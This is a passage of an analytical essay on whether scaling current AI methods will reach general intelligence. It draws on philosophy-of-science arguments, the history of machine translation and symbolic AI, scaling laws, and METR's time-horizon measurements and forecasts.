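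Whether there are any alternatives also depends on what people assume a solution must look like. Rovelli (2016) notes in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* that string theorists call their theory "the only game in town", and that supporters of its rival, loop quantum gravity, say the same of theirs. Each group is right under its own assumptions. In AI, someone who requires a method to work with today's chips and data may find that scaling is the only option, while someone who requires a machine to learn from as little experience as a child does may rule it out.

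Such arguments have clearly failed at least once. In the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Nowry (2024), in *The Shortcomings of Extra-Empirical Justifications for String Theory*, argues that Henri Poincaré's version of the aether theory would have met the standards that Dawid applies to string theory. Physicists later rejected it. This case shows that the rise in probability can be misplaced even when distinguished scientists have thought hard about the problem, though one example cannot show how often such arguments mislead. It also doesn't contradict the theorem, which never guaranteed that a theory without known rivals would be right.

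For AI, the weakest assumption is A4, that more alternatives never make success more likely. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* questions it even for scientific theories. He argues that scientists don't pick theories at random, so the number of unknown rivals need not affect the chance that a particular theory is right. His numerical counterexample is less convincing because it counts the same evidence twice. He imagines ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply some background theory. Ruling out one of those five makes the background theory less likely, and he then lowers the probability of the other four because of that drop. But the ordinary calculation, which raises each of the nine remaining hypotheses from 10% to about 11%, already accounts for it.

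A4 is still reasonable for rival theories that contradict each other, because at most one of them can be right. Technologies don't exclude one another like this. The success of uranium separation did not make plutonium production less likely to work. A4 may even be backwards for a technology, since a goal that many methods can reach is probably easy, which improves the odds for each method. Suppose the chance of success in the example is 0.4 with few alternatives and 0.5 with many. Finding no alternative would then lower the probability of success from 0.47 to about 0.46.

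The lack of rivals is much better evidence that current approaches are the best now available than that they will succeed. If no other method comes close to their results, it is hard to deny that they are the best available, but that doesn't imply success.

### Dawid's reply from past success

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, agrees that a lack of known alternatives is not significant evidence by itself, because scientists may not have been clever or diligent enough to find them. He therefore also considers the field's past record. If earlier theories in the field also had no known rivals, and most of them passed their tests once experiments became possible, then a real shortage of alternatives would explain that success, while scientists' failure to find alternatives would not.

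His main example is the Higgs mechanism. He says physicists trusted it almost unanimously before 2012, although Fischer found less agreement about whether the particle itself would be found. But many theorists also expected the Large Hadron Collider to find supersymmetric particles, heavier partners of the known ones, and it has found none. Rovelli and Nowry both cite this as a reason not to rely on such arguments.

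Nowry also suspects Dawid of the *base rate fallacy*, ignoring how rare success is to begin with. Suppose 1 in 100 proposed theories is right, and that 90% of right theories and 10% of wrong ones have no known rivals. A theory with no known rivals then has about an 8% chance of being right.

Dawid's reply is harder to use in AI because no approach has yet reached general intelligence. Programs built from hand-written rules had few serious rivals for much of the 1970s, but they did not lead to general intelligence. Supporters of scaling can point to narrower goals that neural networks have reached, such as recognising objects in photographs and predicting the shapes of proteins. Critics can reply that those tasks came with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, while general intelligence includes work that has neither. The record therefore helps only if both sides agree on which past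 goals were similar enough to general intelligence.

Dawid also gives weight to a theory that explains things its inventors were not trying to explain. A good parallel in AI is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 mainly for translation, and others soon found that it also worked well on images, speech and proteins. This wider success is a better reason for confidence than the lack of rivals. But Dawid warns that such successes may come from a hidden similarity between the problems, and here the similarity may be only that they all have a lot of data to learn from.

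He also limits his argument. In fields that aim at useful technology, such as the search for a cure, he thinks it plausible that researchers assess an untested approach mainly to decide whether to work on it. On that view, the lack of alternatives to scaling bears mostly on whether scaling is worth pursuing.

### What investment adds as evidence

How much an AI company spends depends on what it stands to lose, as well as on how likely it thinks current approaches are to succeed. Some people take the companies' heavy spending as a sign that these approaches will succeed, and the companies do have relevant private information, because they see the results of unreleased models.

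Suppose a company would lose $1 trillion of its value if a rival reached general intelligence first, and could prevent this by spending $80 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the company puts the chance of general intelligence by this route above 8%. An outsider can infer from the spending that the company puts the chance above 8%, but not that it thinks success is likely. Mark Zuckerberg reasoned this way in September 2025, when he said that Meta might waste a couple of hundred billion dollars but that moving too slowly was the greater risk. Companies that also expect to profit from less capable models need even less confidence in reaching general intelligence to justify the spending.

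Competition therefore makes investment weaker evidence that current approaches are sufficient. Suppose a company would invest with probability 0.9 if they were sufficient and 0.8 if they were not. If we start with a 0.45 probability that they are sufficient, seeing the company invest raises it to only about 0.48. Seeing the company pull out would lower the probability to about 0.29, provided it had not run out of money.

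Investments by several companies are also not independent evidence if each company is reacting to the others. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that reasoned by logic. The United States and Britain soon started large computing programmes too, partly because they feared falling behind. The Japanese project ended without producing the intelligent machines its planners had hoped for. Anyone who treated the three governments' spending as three separate expert judgements would have overestimated the evidence.

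Investment can also make the no-alternatives argument circular. Funders favour scaling because nothing else has worked as well, but other approaches may have achieved little because they received little money. Neglect has the same effect here as difficulty did in the worked example. If few researchers look for alternatives, they will probably find none, even if many exist.

A more serious search for alternatives would make the argument stronger. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that science needs rival theories most when experimental tests are scarce, and Dawid (2020) holds in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* that his own argument is a reason to pursue alternatives, not to suppress them. Suppose better funding cut the chance of missing every alternative, when many exist, from 0.6 to 0.3. If A4 holds and the search still found nothing, the probability that scaling will succeed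 would rise from 0.45 to about 0.59. If the search found an alternative, that probability would fall to about 0.31.

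## Why early success may not lead to the goal

Companies keep investing in current AI approaches largely because those approaches have already solved many problems. In the 1950s, machine translation researchers were confident for the same reason, and they badly misjudged how close they were to their goal. Their critics developed an argument that people now use against scaling.

### The first-step fallacy

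The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel believed that in 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working more than half-time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he wrote that these researchers had solved many problems quickly and come to feel that a working system was "just around the corner". But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were much harder.

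He also warned of the "80% fallacy", the belief that once 80% of a job is done, the rest will take only a quarter of the effort already spent. Suppose a 20-word Russian sentence has enough ambiguous words to allow 30,000 English translations. A program that settles the meaning of all but four words, and leaves three choices for each of those, cuts the number to 3⁴, or 81. It has eliminated 99.7% of the translations, but a random choice among the rest would have only a 1 in 81 chance of being right.

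In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) applied the point to the whole of AI. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose success in extracting mercury from what looked like dirt encouraged them to spend centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He also compared them to a man trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree, who would do better to climb down and discover fire and the wheel. In another version, which the technology site The Decoder retells from a paper by Melanie Mitchell, the mistake is like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree made progress towards a moon landing. Dreyfus called this mistake the *first-step fallacy* and credited the idea to Bar-Hillel.

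The reasoning he objected to runs as follows:

1. A method has solved some of the tasks that make up a larger goal.
2. The remaining tasks differ from the solved ones only in degree, so more of the same method will solve them too.
3. Therefore, the method will reach the goal.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But it is a fallacy to assume that success on some tasks shows that the others differ only in degree. A man who has climbed ten metres up a tree has shown that he can climb, but not that the tree is tall enough to reach his goal. The objection therefore shows that early success alone doesn't establish eventual success. It doesn't show that the remaining tasks are different in kind, which would need separate evidence.

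Dreyfus thought he had that evidence. He divided intelligent activity into four areas, ranging from simple association to everyday language, and argued that digital computer programs could not reproduce the fourth. His main evidence was that one project after another had succeeded early and then stalled.

### The box in the pen

Translation was his clearest case. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. It used 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the researchers had chosen the sentences to suit the system. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that machines might be translating important kinds of text within five years, perhaps three. Bar-Hillel (1962) recalled in *The Future of Machine Translation* that the demonstration proved nothing to experts but made translation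 a matter of international prestige, and that the Soviet Union soon joined in.

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) tried to show that the goal was out of reach. In his example, a boy is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or a playpen. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, and that knowledge isn't in a grammar or a dictionary.

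Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that a computer could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that extra context helps only a reader who already knows about the world.

When colleagues asked why they couldn't give the computer this knowledge, he answered that the computer would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". The list of facts would never end, because anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People work out such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a computer do the same. He concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant.

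Oettinger (1963), who had built an early Russian–English mechanical dictionary, broadly agreed with this critique. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, compared computer translations with human ones. By then, government agencies had spent about $20 million on the research. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and American funding for the field largely ended.

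### How computers learned to translate

The later breakthroughs came from a different method. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM gave a computer millions of sentences from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, the program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

P(e) measures how plausible e is as English, and P(f | e) measures how likely f is as a translation of e. The program estimated both from the records, so nobody had to write rules of grammar. Such systems translated common phrases well but still contained little information about boxes and pens. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. Large language models followed, trained on far more text than there is in all the world's published translations.

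A current language model usually translates Bar-Hillel's passage into French with a word for a playpen. It could have memorised such a famous example. But researchers have written hundreds of newer sentences that depend on similar knowledge, and by 2020 the best trained systems correctly interpreted about 90% of one well-known set. A network that predicts text makes fewer errors if its weights reflect the relative sizes of toy boxes and pens, because those sizes affect what people write. Training therefore supplied much of the encyclopedia without anyone writing it. Writing one by hand proved as hard as Bar-Hillel expected. The Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, collected millions of facts and rules but never produced a program with ordinary common sense.

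Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world and that the methods of his day could not provide it, but he wrongly concluded that no program ever could. Bar-Hillel (1959) had even listed machines that learn to translate among the problems worth studying, though three years later he called speculation about them premature at best. It was premature, because researchers would not have enough computing power or digital text for decades.

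He also warned that a smooth translation with mistakes in 5% of its sentences could be more dangerous than a clumsy one, because readers would have few clues that anything was wrong. That warning still applies. Today's systems make fewer mistakes, but the sentences containing them often read just as smoothly.

### SHRDLU and its small world

Symbolic AI, which relies on hand-written rules for manipulating symbols, had a similar early success. Around 1970, Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English commands to move simulated blocks and pyramids around a table. It also answered questions about what it had done. After Winograd told it that he owned the blocks that were not red, it could work out whether he owned anything in a simulated box.

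Researchers hoped to make such "microworlds" more realistic and gradually join them together. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argue that this failed because the world of business or the theatre makes sense only to people who already understand everyday life, so it can't be described first and connected to the rest of life later. In SHRDLU's world, for instance, owning a block meant only that the block had a label attached to it. To use the word "own" as people do, the program would have needed to know about buying, lending and stealing, and about why anyone wants things.

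Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, traces symbolic AI's trouble to attempts to program computers to understand children's stories. The programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI work, had predicted that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, but in 1982 he called it one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Dreyfus accepted that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, but he saw no reason to think it could succeed.

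Neural networks had the same kind of record at first. In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote that perceptrons usually worked well on very simple problems but got worse very quickly as the tasks became harder. Three years later the mathematician James Lighthill reached a similar verdict on symbolic programs. An observer in the early 1970s could have made the first-step objection to both approaches but could not have used it to predict that neural networks would be the ones to recover.

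### Papert's reply to Dreyfus

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied to an earlier version of Dreyfus's case. He argued that researchers could reasonably take success in a limited area as a sign of how to go forward. He also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one algorithm, or one small computer, as the failure of all of them. Papert argued that a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage a task that was too much for existing ones.

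In chess, the gap between early programs and the world champion turned out to be largely one of degree. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost. In 1972 Dreyfus thought that this program had stopped improving and that computers were still weak amateurs at best. There seemed to be a good reason to expect a limit. A chess player has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means considering about 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences, and a computer 1,000 times as fast can look only about two moves further. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second.

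Papert was less successful on common sense. He denied that AI was stagnating, but symbolic programs did stall on everyday language, and faster computers did not rescue them. His more lasting contribution was to separate four barriers that can hold up research:

- no finite machine can do the task;
- researchers don't yet have the right theory;
- the work costs too much;
- too few people have the skills.

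All four can slow progress, but only the first would make the goal impossible for a machine. A critic who points to a slowdown in AI therefore needs to show its cause.

The first-step objection also applies to every unfinished project, including those that later succeeded. A critic could have called Fermi's test pile only a first step in July 1942, or said the same of the Wrights' glider in 1902. Early success may therefore still be evidence that an approach will reach its goal, even though the objection shows that it isn't proof.

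Early success is weak evidence that a method will reach its goal if methods that eventually fail would often do just as well early on. Suppose a method has a 30% chance of being able to reach its goal, and would pass an early test 90% of the time if it can and 80% of the time if it can't. Passing then raises the 30% only to about 33%. If a method that can't reach the goal would pass just 10% of the time, passing raises it to about 79%. The 1954 demonstration was an easy test because the researchers had chosen the sentences, words and rules to fit one another.

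Old failures can be weak evidence too. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, discussing Dreyfus's work, argued that AI's past boasts and disappointments mattered less and less because researchers had changed their strategy. By the same reasoning, the failure of hand-written rules is weak evidence about systems that learn from data.

### Aeroplanes and rockets

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks deep learning will transform the world and still not lead to human-level intelligence. His *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares deep learning to the engines that made powered flight possible. Aeroplanes changed war, trade and travel, but reaching the moon took rockets, which work on different principles, and no improvement to aeroplanes would have been enough. He adds that 200 years ago nobody could have argued convincingly for or against the idea that chemical rockets would get there.

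Later physics made it possible to work this out. In 1903, the year the Wrights first flew, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation

m₀/m = e^(v/u),

where m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch, m is its mass once the fuel is gone, v is the speed it has to gain and u is the speed of its exhaust. Escaping Earth's gravity takes about 11.2 km/s, and good chemical fuels give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, the rocket must be about 12 times as heavy at launch as when it is empty, which engineers can manage.

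Brooks points out that a larger planet of the same density would have stronger gravity, so the speed needed to escape it would rise in proportion to its diameter. If Earth were twice as wide, the ratio of a rocket's launch mass to its final mass would have to be about 145, and if it were four times as wide, about 21,000. Chemical rockets might then never reach escape speed.

AI has no equation like this, which is a problem for Brooks's conclusion as well as for the optimists'. We know that aeroplanes can't reach the moon because wings need air and there is none in space. Brooks doesn't identify anything comparable that neural networks need and will run out of. He also says that nobody knows how hard human-level intelligence is to build. If so, nobody can yet be sure that current methods won't reach it. He admits that he believed his conclusion before he looked for the analogy.

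A reader who commented on the essay preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once thought that the molecules of living things required a vital force, but chemists learned to make more and more complex ones. On this view, AI could reach its goal through a long series of useful intermediate systems.

### Ladders and trees

Researchers may be unable to tell whether pursuing a method further would reach the goal, but these cases suggest some signs to look for.

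If an approach is on the right track, it should overcome known obstacles without special effort. Bar-Hillel expected that any program that interpreted the ambiguous word "pen" correctly would rely on an arbitrary rule that failed on the next example. Language models instead learned to handle sentences with such words as a by-product of general training. As of 2026, progress only partly fits this pattern, because developers still build special practice environments for particular skills.

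The remaining gap should also shrink on the hardest tasks, not only on average. No jet has flown higher than about 38 km, a ten-thousandth of the way to the moon, so decades of altitude records left almost all of the distance uncovered. Current systems do well by this standard in mathematics, where they have disproved the 1946 unit distance conjecture. They do worse on memory and the physical world, the gaps Hassabis named.

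A method that leads to general intelligence should also transfer to new domains with little change. SHRDLU's rules about blocks were no help with children's stories. The transformer, by contrast, spread far beyond translation, and a single model in 2026 can write software, interpret photographs and prove theorems. Extending this success to household robots is harder because they have much less data to learn from and often no automatic way to check whether they have done a job well.

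## What capability trends show and how far they can be extended

Many people who expect current AI approaches to reach general intelligence base their forecasts on capability trends, which are regular changes in AI systems' scores on some measure as time passes or computation increases. They rely mostly on two trends: a model's prediction loss falls as developers use more computation to train it, and newer models complete longer tasks than older ones. Both trends have lasted for years, but forecasters who extended them have made large mistakes, predicting too much progress in some cases and too little in others.

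### Scaling laws

A language model's loss on one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. Researchers average this over a large body of text. The simple power law aC^(−b), where C is the computation, would let the average fall towards zero, which is impossible because text is partly unpredictable. A better version adds a floor:

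L(C) = E + aC^(−b).

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, so extra computation shrinks only the second term. The DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla estimated E at about 1.69. Chinchilla's loss was about 1.94, or 0.25 above E. If b is 0.15, which is close to the team's estimate, 100 times as much computation would halve that gap and bring the loss to about 1.82.

OpenAI used a law of this form to predict GPT-4's loss. It trained smaller models by the same method, fitted the curve to their results and extended it. These models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, according to a company statement quoted in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023). OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss matched it closely. The company also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. Both predictions could have failed, so they are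 good evidence that the curves continue.

But the loss doesn't show which abilities a model will have, because it is an average over every token. Suppose a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability the model gives those tokens from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of them falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.00045, too little to notice. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the average by the same amount.

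Scores can also jump while the underlying accuracy rises smoothly. If a problem takes ten steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 35%.

OpenAI described one ability on which GPT-4 reversed the earlier trend. Models read about a bet, its odds and its outcome, and had to judge whether the bet had been sensible. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on these questions, so anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still. Instead, it answered nearly all of them correctly.

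The sceptic in Patel's debate observes that language models already predict the next token better than people do. People's remaining advantages therefore lie in other abilities, and surpassing people at prediction did not give the models general intelligence.

### How METR measures time horizons

The other trend is in the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced this measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, explains the method:

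1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
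3. Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve of success against task length for each model and finds the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is logistic. The formula that METR uses is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

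METR first measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025). These figures give a β of about 0.8. With that β, the curve implies that GPT-5 has about a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks.

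A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than someone already familiar with the work.

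In the last step, METR plots the best models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon:

ln h = c₀ + c₁d,

where d is the release date in days. The horizon then doubles every ln 2 / c₁ days.

### The trend so far

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and those that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

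Here are some of METR's measurements for models from OpenAI (GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5) and Anthropic (the Claude models):

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
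| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

Some of the acceleration may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This can't explain the later growth, when the horizon still doubled about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

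Reinforcement learning is another possible cause. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation. A company that uses 1% of its computation for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold at little cost, but one that already uses half can at most double it without a bigger budget.

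In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In November it published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff didn't consider any of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

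### Weaknesses in the measurements

In its January 2026 task set, METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Among tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time, so a task listed at 12 hours might take 3. The longest listed times are especially likely to be too high, since overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. METR's rough correction would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

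METR acknowledged in January 2026 that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Because these models fail so few of the long tasks, the task length at which they are estimated to succeed half the time depends heavily on a handful of results and on the shape of the fitted curve.

METR showed how much the curve matters by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. This can only improve the model's success rate, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it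 had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects the small number of tasks.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. If a mistake doubles every task's length, it doubles every horizon but leaves the growth rate unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but systematic errors could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The data were insufficient to check whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger workers. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the true growth would be faster.

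A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend, using a combined index of test scores, with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models.

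The real gap may be smaller because some requests inside a company are impossible, an objection Naam also discusses. If nobody could fulfil 15% of requests, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. A factor of 33 is also about five doublings, so models could close the gap in less than two years if their horizons on real work grew at the rate seen since 2023. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short time to measure a trend, however.

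### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Exponential growth in the real world always ends at some point. An S-curve starts like an exponential, then slows down and levels off at a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit an S-curve at least as well. They used the 15 leading models up to November 2025 and the formula

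h = K / (1 + e^(−r(d − d₀))),

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and d₀ is the inflection point, the date when the horizon reaches half of K and growth begins to slow. They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. The best models released around that date had horizons of about 95 to 110 minutes in their data, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, so a 10% error on a three-hour horizon counts far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2's horizon of a few seconds. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which treats equal percentage errors alike. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested their curves on the same data they had fitted them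 to. They present a plateau as a plausible alternative, not as an established forecast.

Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. In this model, basic ability reached its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. They also prove that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. If AI progress works this way, past growth depended on new methods arriving as older ones stopped producing gains, and growth would stop if no more arrived.

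Early data cannot show which kind of curve is correct. Long before the inflection point, e^(−r(d − d₀)) is much larger than 1, so the S-curve is almost exactly

h ≈ K e^(r(d − d₀)).

Well below its ceiling, a logistic S-curve is nearly an exponential. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point later by one doubling time gives nearly the same early values, so many different ceilings fit early data about equally well. The S-curve is 1% below the pure exponential when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it reaches 10%. METR's individual measurements are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the shortfall reaches a factor of two only at the inflection point. Many measurements together can reveal a bend somewhat earlier, but not one that is still far off. METR similarly explains on its results page that small differences in early data can produce very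 different ceilings.

Measurements of later models soon disproved the simple S-curve. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes in December 2025, but Ge and colleagues did not include it. The confidence interval for that estimate began at 110 minutes, so it could not rule out the curve on its own. On 20 February 2026, 11 days after the date on their paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. That is more than three times the curve's implied ceiling, and even the lower end of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is well above it.

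The two-part model is harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. The continued exponential growth that METR reported in November counts against the model, although METR had changed the tasks by then. Defenders could also answer that another breakthrough had arrived, which the model allows for. To make the model testable, they would have to specify beforehand what counts as a breakthrough.

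Growth could also speed up. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes T days, all later doublings fit into

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T.

With T at 131 days, the horizon would pass every finite length within 3.6 years. AI that speeds up AI research could cause growth of this kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether this was happening. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup.

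Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who did not take part in the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Outsiders can't properly check the basis for this because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

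### Extrapolations that missed

Cotra's 2026 forecast shows how quickly a careful forecast can go out of date. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours. Extending the long-run trend gave her somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case the recent speed-up was real. She put a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours. She withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. More than half the doublings she expected for the year had happened within weeks.

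Her new guess was more than 100 hours by December. METR's original tasks can't test that guess because they don't give reliable estimates above 16 hours. The same post gave stronger evidence that she had been too cautious. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours.

Forecasters also underestimated what models can do without writing out any reasoning. Researchers predicted from data up to April 2026 that the time horizon for such answers might exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, probably already has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes.

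Others expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential line, which a commenter in tdo's thread read as an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Yet Mowshowitz finds that AI is now speeding up research at Anthropic several months earlier than in the scenario, so a forecast can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another.

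The largest forecasting error came from extending the loss curve. In Patel's debate of December 2023, the sceptic says scaling curves imply that training an AI reliable and smart enough to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations. A footnote defines the target as paper-length text that nobody could distinguish from a person's writing. A judge reading a long text has many chances to notice something odd, so the model's loss must be extremely close to the floor E, and the last part of that gap takes the most computation to close. The sceptic concludes that developers would need about 100,000 times as much data as they seemed to have.

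Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, five billion times less than the sceptic's figure of 10³⁵. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-5.5 Pro, the model that repeatedly disproved the unit distance conjecture, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. A million chips, each running nonstop at 10¹⁵ operations a second for 100 days, would perform about 9 × 10²⁷ operations. Even a training run that large would be more than ten million times smaller than 10³⁵.

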